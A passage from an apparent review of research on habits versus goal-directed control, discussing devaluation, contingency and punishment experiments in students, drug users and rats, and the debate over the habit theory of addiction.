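But Johri and colleagues also found that people who could say afterwards which swipe earned which coin were significantly more likely to be goal-directed (p = 0.003). Someone who has forgotten that swiping left earns silver can still pick silver coins out of a display. But they don't know which way to swipe for silver, even if they want it, so swiping both ways is reasonable. Knowing which way to swipe for each cue, which is closer to what a habit consists of, did not predict who was habitual.

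The habitual group's poor knowledge may itself be a result of habit, since a person who swipes out of habit may pay little attention to which coin each swipe earns. Johri and colleagues also point out that people may not be able to report the associations that drive a habit. Still, Manusky and colleagues' drug experiment showed that overtrained mice knew what the lever did, and there is no comparable evidence for the people who swiped both ways. The participants had also all trained for the same time, and on a ratio schedule, which tends to keep rats goal-directed.

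Watson and colleagues point out that insensitivity is the absence of an effect, and that habit is only one possible cause. People may also be confused, may not have learned what their actions earn, or may try different responses once they notice that no rewards are coming. I think the people who show insensitivity in the coin task are most likely a mixture of these and people who do have habits, but nobody has yet measured the proportions.

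### When pressing no longer pays

When it is hard to change what people want, an experimenter can leave the reward alone and change the contingency, so that an action that used to earn the reward now interferes with getting it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) did this in three preregistered experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students, reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

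In training, a shape appeared on the screen, and each second in which the student pressed a key had a 60% chance of earning coins. A second without a press earned nothing. In the test, a second with a press still had a 60% chance of earning coins, but a second without one had a 90% chance. Over two minutes, a student who pressed every second could expect 72 rewards, and one who never pressed could expect 108. Over three days, each student trained four times as much with one shape as with another.

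The students adapted equally well with both shapes. In the largest experiment, they pressed in 91% of seconds during training with either shape. In the test, this fell to 40% for the shape with more training and 38% for the other. Molinero and colleagues had found a slight sign of an overtraining effect in the first experiment when they looked only at each student's first test, but they didn't find it in the larger one.

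Some students did keep pressing. After each block, Molinero and colleagues had asked the students how much pressing produced or prevented the coins, and those who kept pressing were more likely to think that it still produced them. Pressing made sense given that belief. Like the students who missed the announcement about gold, they chose badly because of a false belief, and they would have done so however goal-directed they were.

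Three days of practice may still have created a habit that the test missed. Coins kept arriving during the test, so students could learn that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and they had two minutes to act on it. A weak habit could have faded too soon to affect the totals. Molinero and colleagues think the test was probably not sensitive enough.

### Half a second to respond

Healthy people do show habits when they have almost no time to think. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019), people learned which response went with each of four symbols, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the symbols. People who had practised for four days gave the old response more often than those who had practised for one session, but only when they had between 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare.

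This experiment changed which response was correct, not whether people wanted the reward. Luque and colleagues found something similar with devalued rewards. After three days of training, people chose correctly, but when they had half a second or less to respond, a devalued reward slowed them more if they had trained for longer. The extra delay disappeared when they had four seconds.

This is compatible with the result of de Wit and colleagues' stock market task, in which long training made no difference even though people had to be quick. They had a full second for each symbol and only had to refrain from pressing. Du and Haith (2025) found that choosing which response to make becomes habitual more readily than deciding whether to respond. In the snack experiments and Molinero and colleagues' test, people also only had to hold back, and they had plenty of time.

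A person's goal sensitivity can therefore depend on how long they have to choose. Someone who gives the old answer after 400 milliseconds and the right one after two seconds has the same goal and the same learned habit both times, but the extra time lets them act on the goal.

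## People dependent on drugs in laboratory tests of goal sensitivity

Many people dependent on a drug say they want to stop, and some say they hardly enjoy it any more, but they keep taking it. The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins built the habit theory of addiction on Dickinson's account of actions and habits. According to this theory, people keep taking the drug because their drug seeking no longer depends on whether they want it.

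Everitt sets out the theory in a 2014 review, *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*. People first take a drug because they like its effects, and at that stage their drug seeking is goal-directed. Outside the laboratory, looking for a drug doesn't reliably lead to getting it, and Everitt thinks that repeated seeking under these conditions creates habits. Cues associated with the drug then trigger the seeking automatically, whatever the drug is worth to the person at the time, and sometimes after they have decided not to take it. Everitt accepts that cues can also produce craving, which may lead to goal-directed drug seeking. But craving often predicts drug use poorly, and he suggests that people may sometimes report craving afterwards to make sense of what they did.

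The theory's main support comes from animals. *Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for alcohol and another for food pellets. When the experimenters paired the rewards with illness, the rats pressed less for food but not for alcohol. The paper also combines ten rodent studies, with 404 animals, that compared animals exposed to alcohol with unexposed ones. The exposed animals changed their behavior less when a reward was devalued or when the link between action and reward changed, but they still changed it, so alcohol had weakened their goal-directed control without abolishing it.

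Researchers can't easily make people who depend on cocaine or heroin stop wanting the drug, so they have mostly tested drug users with points, snacks and mild electric shocks instead.

### Cocaine users who pressed for worthless points

Karen Ersche and colleagues ran the best-known of these tests, reported in *Carrots and sticks fail to change behavior in cocaine addiction* (2016). They tested 72 people who were dependent on cocaine and still using it, and 53 people with no history of chronic drug or alcohol abuse. Participants saw a picture of an animal and learned by trial and error whether to press the left or the right button. The correct button brought up a picture of a second animal and points towards a cash reward, while the wrong one brought up an empty box.

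The experimenters then announced that some of the second animals no longer earned points. In the slips-of-action test, the first animals appeared again, and participants had to press only for those that led to an animal still worth points. They got no feedback. The cocaine users pressed for the valuable animals as often as the other participants, but pressed more often for the worthless ones (p < 0.001).

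Someone might press for a worthless animal because they have trouble remembering instructions or holding back. Ersche and colleagues therefore added a control task in which participants only had to remember which pictures to skip. The cocaine users also did worse on this task, but the difference in the slips-of-action test remained after the researchers adjusted for control-task performance (p = 0.004).

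The same people also pressed foot pedals to prevent shocks that pictures warned of, in a task much like de Wit and colleagues' shock experiment. The experimenters disconnected one wrist from the shocks after short training and again after long training. Even after long training, the cocaine users pressed the pedal for the safe wrist about as often as the other participants. They differed mainly in preventing fewer of the real shocks, although their skin responses suggested that they had learned to fear the warnings just as well.

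The cocaine users seemed to act out of habit when working for points but not when avoiding shocks, so they probably had not lost goal-directed control in general. Ersche and colleagues suggest that cocaine users form reward habits more readily but have too little motivation to avoid harm.

### What the cocaine users had learned

The cocaine users had also learned the first part of the points task less well. They made more mistakes when they saw two of the second animals, one of them now worthless, and had to press the button that earned the other. The slips-of-action test depends on that kind of knowledge. If a picture of a cat used to lead to a dog, and the experimenter says the dog is now worthless, a participant who never learned that the cat led to the dog can't know to stop pressing when the cat appears.

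A participant who has no habits and wants only the valuable points might remember what four of the six animals led to and press whenever she is unsure. On average, she would press for all the valuable animals and a third of the worthless ones. The cocaine users showed the same pattern, pressing normally for the valuable animals and too often for the worthless ones. A habit would also produce this pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

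In Ersche and colleagues' analysis, cocaine addiction accounted for about 13% of the variation in how habitual people's behavior seemed. Poor accuracy during training and stressful life events were stronger predictors, and a model that included them accounted for 31%.

Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation*, reanalysed the data to see whether poor learning could explain the whole result. Their model keeps a running estimate, V, of the reward for pressing a given button when a given animal appears. After each press, it updates the estimate by

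new V = V + α(R − V),

where R is the reward that the person got and α is their learning rate. If V starts at 0 and two presses in a row each earn a reward of 1, a person with α = 0.5 reaches an estimate of 0.75, but a person with α = 0.1 reaches only 0.19. The cocaine users had lower learning rates. But Lim and colleagues found that whether someone used cocaine still helped to predict how habitual they seemed, and concluded that poor learning was not enough to explain the difference.

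This only partly answers the objection. The learning rate in their main model describes how quickly people learned which button earned points. It doesn't measure whether they noticed which second animal came with the points, which they needed to know to stop pressing for the right pictures. Ersche and some of the same colleagues later acknowledged that the cocaine users' learning problems might invalidate the devaluation test.

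For that reason, Ersche, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits*, changed how much the reward depended on the action instead of changing the reward's value. They tested 48 men with cocaine use disorder and 42 men without it. In each one-second trial, pressing a button gave a 60% chance of winning 20 pence. At first, not pressing earned nothing, but in some later blocks it gave the same 60% chance of winning. The men without the disorder pressed less in those blocks, while the men with it hardly changed how often they pressed.

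However, the cocaine users also continued to believe that pressing helped them win, like the students who kept pressing in Molinero and colleagues' test. Unlike those students, they lost no money by pressing, since a man could expect 72 coins from a block of 120 trials whether he pressed every time or never. They wasted some effort, but this is weak evidence that they were acting against a goal.

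### Drug users who adjusted

Hogarth, Lam-Cassettari and colleagues found no such difference in two experiments with people seeking treatment for drug use (*Intact goal-directed control in treatment-seeking drug users*, 2019). Participants could earn points for water or crisps in the first experiment, and for Coca-Cola or chocolate in the second, which used a harder training schedule. The researchers let participants have their fill of one reward and then tested their choices without feedback. Drug users and comparison participants both chose that reward less often, and the size of the change did not differ significantly between the groups.

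Hogarth and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, and it favoured no difference between the groups. But they acknowledge that their samples were small and that they had not matched the groups. If the comparison participants were worse at such tasks for some other reason, the study could have missed a real impairment in the drug users.

The drug users in these experiments knew which response earned which reward. This was fairly easy to learn with only two responses and two rewards, whereas Ersche and colleagues' participants had to remember what followed each of six pictures. A defender of habit theory could argue that an easy choice between two snacks hides people's habits by letting them think, while a critic could argue that the harder task measures memory. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a demanding test in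 which drug users and other people had first learned the contingencies equally well.

In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (2020), Hogarth reviews 11 devaluation tests of drug users from seven papers, including these two experiments. Eight went against habit theory and three supported it. In all three, the drug users who seemed habitual also knew less about the task. Habitual learning could explain why they knew less about the outcomes, as it could in Johri and colleagues' coin task. But Hogarth points out that they also knew less about which button to press for each picture, and a habit should consist of that link between picture and button. He thinks they were less engaged in the task or had more general cognitive difficulties.

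A tally of 8 to 3 makes the evidence look clearer than it is, because it counts small and large experiments equally. It also counts Ersche and colleagues' cocaine users twice, for habit theory in the points task and against it in the shock task.

Hogarth explains addiction as excessive goal-directed choice. Drug users value the drug highly, and sadness, stress or withdrawal makes them value it even more, so that for a time it outweighs their wish to abstain. He cites two experiments in which putting people in a bad mood increased their choice of the drug. On this account, an addicted person could have high goal sensitivity. They would take the drug because they wanted it at that moment, and they would stop if they no longer wanted it.

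### Alcohol, nicotine, cocaine and opioids

For alcohol, Giannone and colleagues found only two devaluation studies in people. In one, abstinent patients knew less than other participants about which response earned which reward. The other, *Intact corticostriatal control of goal-directed action in Alcohol Use Disorder* (van Timmeren, Quail and colleagues, 2020), tested 38 patients and 22 other people. The researchers made one of two snacks unappealing with a bitter solution and a video of food infested with waxworms. Both groups then chose that snack less, with no detectable difference between them. Giannone and colleagues conclude that the human evidence for stronger habits in alcohol use disorder is limited.

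Researchers have tested choices of the drug itself most often with nicotine. In the experiments that Hogarth reviews, young smokers chose between points for tobacco and points for chocolate. They chose tobacco less after smoking as much as they wanted, reading health warnings or taking nicotine through a nasal spray. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards*, a 2020 review, reports that none of the four studies that checked found that more dependent smokers changed their choices less, as they should have if addiction were a habit. One experiment with picture rewards did find less goal sensitivity among more dependent smokers, although heavy smokers as a group did not differ from non-smokers.

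The evidence for habit is strongest for cocaine, because the cocaine users differed from other people both when points lost their value and when pressing no longer made a difference. But poor learning may explain the first result, and false beliefs may explain the second. Researchers have studied opioids least. None of the 11 tests that Hogarth reviews was limited to people dependent on opioids. Of the 70 cocaine users in Lim and colleagues' analysis, 48 were also dependent on opiates, but in the original experiment only cocaine addiction predicted habitual responding. Ersche and colleagues recommended testing people who are dependent only on opiates.

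Reviewers still disagree about whether people with substance use disorders have weaker goal-directed control. Doñamayor, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-directed and habitual control in human substance use*, call the evidence mixed, but note that more severely affected groups have seemed more habitual in some tasks. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) is more favourable to habit theory, and reports that several compulsive disorders, including alcohol use disorder, are associated with weaker goal-directed control, often in proportion to their severity. van Timmeren and Clark (2026), in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, find no consistent support for a general imbalance between goals and habits in people with substance use disorders. They also cite a meta-analysis of 14 studies on whether a cue for a particular reward makes people work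 harder for it, which found no significant difference between people with and without substance use disorders.

Part of the difficulty is that most of these experiments don't test drug taking itself. Van Timmeren and Clark distinguish a general tendency to form habits from a habit of using a particular drug. A man might learn about points and snacks in the usual way and still light a cigarette every time he steps outside, without considering whether he wants one. The tobacco experiments come closer to his case, but the smokers in them chose deliberately between two rewards. They show that people dependent on nicotine can act on the present value of tobacco, but not that they always do.

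### The two-step task

Many other studies of drug users use the two-step task, which tests whether people plan using knowledge of how one choice leads to another, as a model-based learner does, or only repeat choices that were rewarded. The task doesn't devalue a reward.

*Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues, 2016) used a version in which a person first chooses between two patterns. Pattern A leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and an orange screen 30% of the time, and pattern B does the reverse. Each screen then offers two more patterns, each with its own chance of winning 25 cents. These chances drift slowly over 200 rounds.

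Suppose someone picks A, happens to land on the orange screen and wins. A model-free learner will tend to pick A again because it was followed by a win, even though A leads to the orange screen only 30% of the time. A model-based learner will tend to switch to B, which leads there 70% of the time. Over many rounds, the researchers can estimate how much each person relies on model-based planning.

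Gillan and colleagues gave the task online to 548 people in the United States, and then to another 1,413. They asked everyone about psychiatric symptoms rather than selecting people with a diagnosis. In the larger group, people with more symptoms of alcohol addiction, eating disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) relied less on planning. Symptoms of depression and anxiety were not linked to less planning.

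They then analysed the answers to all 209 questions to see which symptoms often occurred together, and found three dimensions. One, which they called compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, included symptoms of several diagnoses. People's model-based learning was 17% weaker for each standard deviation higher they scored on this dimension. The other two dimensions, anxious depression and social withdrawal, were not associated with weaker model-based learning.

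This study is much larger than those that compare patients with other people, and the main result from the first group appeared again in the second. But symptoms were only one of several influences on planning. People with higher IQs planned more and older people planned less, although older people also reported fewer symptoms. Gillan and colleagues measured everything at about the same time, so they can't say whether weak planning leads to compulsive behaviour.

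The task is also a weaker measure of habit than its use in addiction research suggests. The reward is always money, which people presumably want throughout, so nothing in the task changes their goal. Model-free learners respond to whether they have just won, whereas a habit in Dickinson's sense persists whatever the reward is now worth. Gillan and colleagues found no relation between model-free learning and any of the symptoms. They cite earlier work in which people with weaker model-based learning were also less sensitive to devaluation, which gives the task some indirect relevance. But *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of alcohol use disorder, notes that people who misunderstand the instructions can look model-free.

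That study did find that goal-directed behaviour predicted how much people's intentions about drinking affected their drinking in daily life. Giannone and colleagues also describe findings that young men who planned less in the task were more likely to develop binge drinking over the next three years. Among people treated for alcohol dependence, planning helped predict relapse when the researchers also considered what patients expected alcohol to do for them. The task therefore seems to measure something relevant to drinking, even if it is not habit.

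### Rats whose habits kept them off cocaine

Habit theorists usually have a harmful habit in mind, such as heading for a dealer. In *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019) found a habit that led rats away from cocaine. They let 25 thirsty rats choose between a lever for water and a lever for an intravenous dose of cocaine, and 24 preferred water.

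The researchers then let the rats drink for one or two hours before the session. The rats were no longer thirsty, but they still preferred water to cocaine. In later sessions, the rats could also drink freely between choices. At first they still chose water, though they left it undrunk about half the time. On average, they did not prefer cocaine until the fourth of these sessions, and the preference was not statistically clear until the seventh.

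Free water between choices may have taught the rats that they didn't need to press for it, which would change the contingency as well as the water's value. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, therefore ran a more standard test. Twenty rats chose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and picked cocaine only about 27% of the time. The researchers then gave half of the rats their fill of saccharin, and later made the same rats ill after drinking it. After each treatment, they tested all the rats with both levers present and no rewards. The treated rats still preferred the saccharin lever to the cocaine lever, about as strongly as the untreated rats did. The devaluation had worked, because the treated rats drank much less saccharin than the untreated rats when offered it afterwards.

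Hogarth argues that animals rarely show habits when they can choose between two rewards, and that habits therefore can't explain much human drug use, since people usually have alternatives. These experiments are evidence against his claim about animals, although the second experiment had only ten rats in each group and could have missed a small effect. They also don't support the view that habit drives addiction, because the habit kept the rats away from the drug.

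Vandaele and colleagues conclude that inflexible choice can sometimes favour abstinence. A former drinker who orders lemonade without thinking may be safer than one who decides each evening whether to drink. Ersche and colleagues similarly recommended, based on their 2016 results, training cocaine users in better habits to replace drug taking.

### Testing a single patient

The experiments so far compare groups, but a clinician would need to know whether a particular patient's drug use still depends on what the patient wants. That requires a test that gives about the same result when the patient takes it again.

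Behavioural tasks often give inconsistent scores when the same person repeats them. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, people repeated a large set of tasks and questionnaires. Reliability, where 1 means perfect consistency, averaged 0.80 for the questionnaires but only 0.45 for the tasks. If scores in a population have a standard deviation of s and a test has reliability r, the typical error in one person's score is s × √(1 − r). With r = 0.45, this is 0.74s, so a 95% margin of error extends about 1.45 standard deviations either way, which could put an average person in the top or bottom tenth.

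Reliability varies widely between tasks, and the two-step task may be more reliable than most. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports a reliability of 0.95, compared with about 0.7 in an earlier review, but also finds that the estimates were imprecise. A devaluation test is hard to repeat because a person who has taken it once knows that a reward may suddenly lose its value.

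Error rates are a bigger problem. In Ersche and colleagues' 2021 experiment, 25% of the cocaine users and 7% of the other men met the criterion for habitual responding. Suppose a clinic used this criterion to screen 1,000 people, 100 of them dependent on cocaine. It would flag 25 of the 100 and miss 75. It would also flag 63 of the other 900, so more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would not be dependent on cocaine.

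Clinicians can find out whether someone is dependent on cocaine by asking and by testing the person's urine, so few would use a button-pressing task for that. They might want to use it to find out which dependent patients act from habit. But nobody has an independent way to establish that, so we can't calculate how often the test would be wrong. The proportion of people who seem habitual also depends heavily on the task. Johri and colleagues classed 46% of their healthy participants as habitual, compared with 7% here.

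Hogarth lists studies in which temporary conditions such as stress, drinking alcohol and lack of sleep also made people less sensitive to devaluation, as did schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and being a young child. Other people may seem insensitive because they still want the devalued reward, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found with snacks. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* studied 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. It found that patients with OCD did not plan less than the others, but patients who described themselves as more compulsive did, whatever their diagnosis.

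None of these tests can support a diagnosis of lost control in one person. A patient who keeps pressing for worthless points may have formed a habit in the past hour, forgotten what the buttons do or slept badly, and a clinician cannot infer from the result whether he would still buy cocaine if he stopped wanting it. A more useful assessment would need to involve the drug itself, and at least check that the patient understood the task and no longer wanted the devalued reward.

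## Drug use under punishment and under payment to abstain

A smoker who lights a cigarette the week after a heart attack may want it as much as he ever did. The outcome devaluation test is of little use in his case because it applies to people who have stopped wanting the reward. To study someone like him, researchers leave the drug's value unchanged and either punish drug use or pay people to abstain.

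In addiction science, compulsion means drug seeking that continues despite punishment or serious harm. It differs from habit because a compulsive user may want the drug intensely, and because habits usually weaken once they bring a bad result, as they did in Adams's overtrained rats. In the strict version of compulsion theory that Hogarth sets out, however, compulsion is a habit that no longer weakens after bad results.

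A strong desire can look like this from the outside. Suppose one user values a dose at 10 and puts the harm he expects from it at 6. He takes the drug because 10 is more than 6. Another user values the dose at only 5 and also puts the harm at 6, but the harm has no effect on what he does. Both keep using. If the harm doubled to 12, the first would stop and the second would not. An experiment that tested only a harm of 6 couldn't tell them apart.

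### Rats that accept shocks for cocaine

In 2004 Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza looked in rats for three signs that resemble the criteria for diagnosing addiction in people: continuing to respond while a signal showed that no cocaine was available, working harder and harder for a single dose, and continuing to respond when a mild foot shock came with the cocaine. According to *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, about a fifth of the rats showed these signs after 100 days of taking cocaine, but not after 40.

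Pelloux and colleagues punished rats for seeking cocaine rather than for taking it. Half the time, pressing a "seeking" lever gave the rats access to a second lever that delivered cocaine. The other half, it gave them a shock and no access. All the rats that had taken cocaine only briefly stopped seeking it, but about a fifth of those with a long history of cocaine kept seeking it.

Vanderschuren and Everitt reported in 2004 that cocaine seeking becomes compulsive after prolonged use. *Animal Models of Compulsive Eating Behavior* describes their method, conditioned suppression, which measures how much a cue for a coming shock reduces an animal's reward seeking. In a more recent experiment, *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits*, rats sought cocaine for 15 minutes at a time before receiving any, and the experimenters then punished the seeking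 with mild shocks. An algorithm sorted 18% of the rats into a highly compulsive group, 41% into an intermediate group and 41% into a group that mostly gave up seeking.

Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020) note in *The transition to compulsion in addiction* that roughly the same share of human cocaine users, a fifth, become addicted. The match may be partly coincidence, because the share of animals that persist despite punishment depends on the reward. When mice could use light to switch on their own dopamine neurons, which most addictive drugs also affect, about half kept doing so despite shocks.

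### From seeking to compulsive seeking

Lüscher and colleagues separate seeking a drug from taking it. A man who spends the afternoon looking for a dealer hasn't had the drug yet, so its immediate effects can't explain his search. They apply the habit theory mainly to seeking. Taking the drug may remain goal-directed for much longer, because an injection reliably has an immediate effect.

In rats, early drug seeking depends on the dorsomedial striatum, a brain region that supports goal-directed action, but later seeking depends on the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum. Rats at this later stage kept seeking cocaine after researchers devalued it. Switching off the dorsolateral striatum made them sensitive to devaluation again.

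Most rats with an established habit of seeking alcohol stopped when researchers began to punish them for it, and the dorsolateral region then lost its control over their behaviour. The region stayed in control in the few that carried on. Lüscher and colleagues therefore propose that compulsive seeking requires both a strong habit and a failure of the frontal regions that would normally override it.

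Their most direct evidence comes from rats that kept seeking cocaine despite shocks. One frontal region, the prelimbic cortex, was unusually inactive in these rats. Stimulating it made them seek less cocaine, and inhibiting it in other rats made those rats seek more despite the shocks. However, the region is also involved in pain, and the experimenters didn't check whether stimulating or inhibiting it changed how much the shocks hurt.

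*Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* supports the habit account, using a devaluation test in which rats became sated with cocaine. But in another experiment, rats had to solve a series of different puzzles to get cocaine, and their seeking stayed goal-directed, yet some later resisted punishment. Lüscher and colleagues argue that this result doesn't bear on compulsive seeking, because the experimenters punished the rats only for taking the drug.

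The mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons are harder to classify, because their persistence may have been goal-directed. In the mice that accepted shocks, a pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps work out what rewards are worth, had grown stronger, so these mice may have overvalued the reward compared with the shock. Lüscher and colleagues suggest that this could be an early stage, before frontal control is lost, but they list the question as open.

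### Wanting the drug too much

Hogarth thinks overvaluing the drug, especially in a bad mood, explains most addiction. On his view, addicted people consider the harms, but the value they place on the drug outweighs them.

Some of Hogarth's evidence comes from studies of economic demand, which ask people how much of a drug they would buy at various prices. How much they would take when it costs almost nothing mainly reflects how much they value it. The price at which they would stop buying, called the breakpoint, also reflects how strongly costs deter them. If insensitivity to cost drove addiction, more dependent people should differ from others mainly in their breakpoints. In the reviews Hogarth cites, dependence is more consistently related to how much people would take at a low price. An exception is a study in which student drinkers with a family history of alcoholism cut back less than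 others when they imagined having responsibilities the next day.

People's answers about imaginary purchases show only their stated goals. Experiments in which people choose between a drug and another reward are better evidence of their actual goals. In these experiments too, people who are more dependent on heroin, cocaine, alcohol or tobacco choose the drug more often.

The mood experiments test the other half of Hogarth's theory. In one, smokers smoked until they had had enough, and the researchers then put them in a good or bad mood. People in the good-mood group chose tobacco less often than before, as expected after devaluation, but those whose mood had worsened chose it more often. The choices brought no cigarettes at the time, so the bad mood seems to have raised the value people expected from smoking. In the other experiment, drinkers read a gloomy or cheerful statement before each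 choice between points for alcohol and points for food. The gloomy statements increased the choice of alcohol among people who said they drank to cope with bad feelings.

Mood probably matters more for some people than for others. Hogarth acknowledges that many studies found no relation between how dependent people are on alcohol and how much a bad mood increases their motivation to drink. The effect is stronger in people who have psychiatric symptoms or drink to cope. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, a study of 443 adults, suggests that bad moods and habits can work together. Participants learned to press a key to prevent a scream or a scraping noise, and the experimenters then made one sound much quieter. People who kept pressing to prevent the quiet sound tended to report more problems such as heavy drinking, gambling and binge eating, but symptoms of depression and anxiety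 accounted for the relationship.

Hogarth also suggests that rats may accept shocks because they value cocaine highly. If so, the rats that accept shocks should also value the drug more on other measures. He found 15 animal studies that tested this. In 11, the animals that kept taking the drug despite punishment also valued it more, and in four they didn't. He suggests that some animals may also take more of the drug to relieve the distress that the shocks cause.

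This count is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine of the 11 favourable studies measured the drug's value by how hard animals would work for it as the number of lever presses required rose, or in a similar way. But an animal that ignores costs would also keep working, and Hogarth himself treats the breakpoint as a measure of sensitivity to cost when he discusses people. Five of the 11 studies also selected addiction-prone rats using Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues' three criteria, one of which is working harder for the drug, so a finding that these rats work harder partly reflects how they were selected. Hogarth notes that some of the studies also correlated the two measures directly and found the same relationship, which avoids the selection problem but not the first one.

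Lüscher and colleagues reply to Hogarth that experiments have not yet shown that goal-directed motivation is heightened specifically for drugs. They point out that the treatment-seeking drug users who adjusted normally in Hogarth and colleagues' tests were already less motivated to get water and food. Lüscher and colleagues think this could reflect impaired goal-directed motivation and a narrower range of goals. Hogarth could answer that someone who values a drug very highly would naturally care less about water and food.

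### Paying people not to use drugs

Contingency management is a treatment that rewards people for a behaviour such as abstaining. For example, a clinic might give a patient a voucher each time a urine test shows no cocaine. The treatment has had some success, which seems to conflict with the idea that addicted people can't respond to incentives.

Lüscher and colleagues don't accept that patients abstaining in return for vouchers counts against their theory. They never claimed that drug seeking is compulsive in every situation, and they expect that offering people alternative goals will help them override a habit. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the theory. If a voucher can restore goal-directed control, the patient still had the capacity for it and was not using it in his usual surroundings.

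The payment can work without making the drug less attractive, because it gives the patient something to lose by using. The user for whom a dose is worth 10 and the harm 6 gains 4 by taking the drug, so a payment worth 5 would lead him to abstain. When the payments ended, he would start again. His relapse wouldn't show that he had lost control, because he would have followed his own goals both when he stopped and when he restarted. A payment worth 3 would fail, but a clinician would be wrong to conclude that he couldn't respond to money.

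For this reason, varying the size of the reward is more informative than offering a single one. Researchers have done this in laboratory experiments where people choose repeatedly between a drug and something else. In some of these experiments, people take the drug they choose. Hogarth cites seven studies in which people chose the drug less often when the alternative was larger, including a 1994 study of cocaine by Higgins, Bickel and Hughes.

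One of the seven also compared people with more and less severe drinking problems. The researchers had 127 student drinkers choose between points for alcohol and points for food, and sometimes offered more food points or lengthened the wait for the alcohol points. Students with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol more often overall, but there was no sign that larger food rewards or longer delays influenced them less than those with fewer symptoms. They seemed to want alcohol more, but to take the food and the delay into account as much as the others did. People with severe addictions might respond differently from students choosing points.

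In similar experiments, most rats prefer food to cocaine, but a small minority prefer cocaine. Lüscher and colleagues think this minority corresponds to the animals that will become compulsive. They cite a study in which rats that chose alcohol over sweetened water at the start later kept drinking alcohol even when it came with shocks or tasted bitter. But Hogarth's theory predicts this too, since rats that value alcohol highly from the start should put up with more to get it.

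### People who don't know what causes their losses

The heart patient presumably knows that smoking is bad for him. Other people keep doing something harmful because they haven't connected it with the harm. *Pathways to the persistence of drug use despite its adverse consequences* (McNally, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes failing to recognise the consequences of drug use from giving them too little weight and from failing to act on them.

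Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues built a computer game to tell such explanations apart (*Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, 2021). Their 135 participants earned points by clicking on two planets, and each click had a 50% chance of winning 100 points. After the first six minutes, clicking on one planet had a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship, which took a fifth of the player's points six seconds later. Clicking on the other planet attracted a harmless ship just as often. The best strategy was to click only on the safe planet.

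After nine minutes with the pirates, 43 people strongly preferred the safe planet, while the other 92 still clicked on both about equally. These 92 tried just as hard as the others and disliked losing points as much, but valued winning them slightly less, so greed doesn't explain their choices. They had learned which kind of ship attacked, but not which planet attracted it. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* found a similar pattern in 48 rats, where insensitivity to punishment was unrelated to how fearful the rats were or how eagerly they sought rewards.

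In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the same team added a step. They told players, in words and with a diagram, which planet was attracting the pirates. Players had to answer questions about this correctly before starting a final three-minute block.

Of the 404 people in the three experiments, 104 had already learned on their own to avoid the dangerous planet. Another 191 began to avoid it only once they had the information, and then did so about as well as the first group. The remaining 109 still didn't avoid it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues use "compulsive" to describe this last group's behavior, not to explain it.

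### What information can separate

Telling people what causes a penalty changes their beliefs and little else. The 191 people wanted to win points both before and after they were told. The planets still gave as many points, the pirates still took as many, and any habit of clicking on both planets had no time to fade. Since their choices changed when only their beliefs did, they had been making a mistake, and their choices had depended on their goals all along. They were like the misinformed chooser with the swapped labels in the tea and coffee example.

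Devaluation tests can't separate mistakes from loss of control as directly, so researchers still disagree about the cocaine users Ersche and colleagues studied. An experimenter can find out whether people keep working for a worthless reward out of ignorance by telling them which action earns it and watching what they do next.

If people don't change their behavior after getting the information, the result is much harder to interpret. They may not believe the information, they may not care about the penalty, they may reason badly, or something may be stopping them from acting on what they know. The 109 people who persisted could answer questions about the pirates correctly, but the evidence suggests a less dramatic explanation than an inability to stop.

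In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment online with 267 people from 24 countries and found almost the same proportions. Seventy learned from experience, 126 changed after receiving the information, and 71 persisted. After each block, the researchers asked people how they had divided their clicks between the planets and how they should have divided them to win the most points.

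The 71 described their clicks accurately and thought they had divided them well. If they had been clicking out of habit, they might have misjudged what they were doing or said they should have done something else. Some still blamed the safe planet for attacks, although they had just passed a test on which planet was responsible. Others updated their beliefs and came to like the dangerous planet less, but this hardly changed which strategy they thought best. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the problem lies between what these people believe and what they decide to do.

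Most of these people were therefore probably making a mistake too, one of poor reasoning rather than missing information. This is uncertain, because they gave their opinions after playing and may have been justifying their choices. They also had only three minutes to use the information, and on average they did move slightly towards the safe planet. But nobody in this game went far against their own advice, unlike an addicted person who says that he shouldn't be using and uses anyway.

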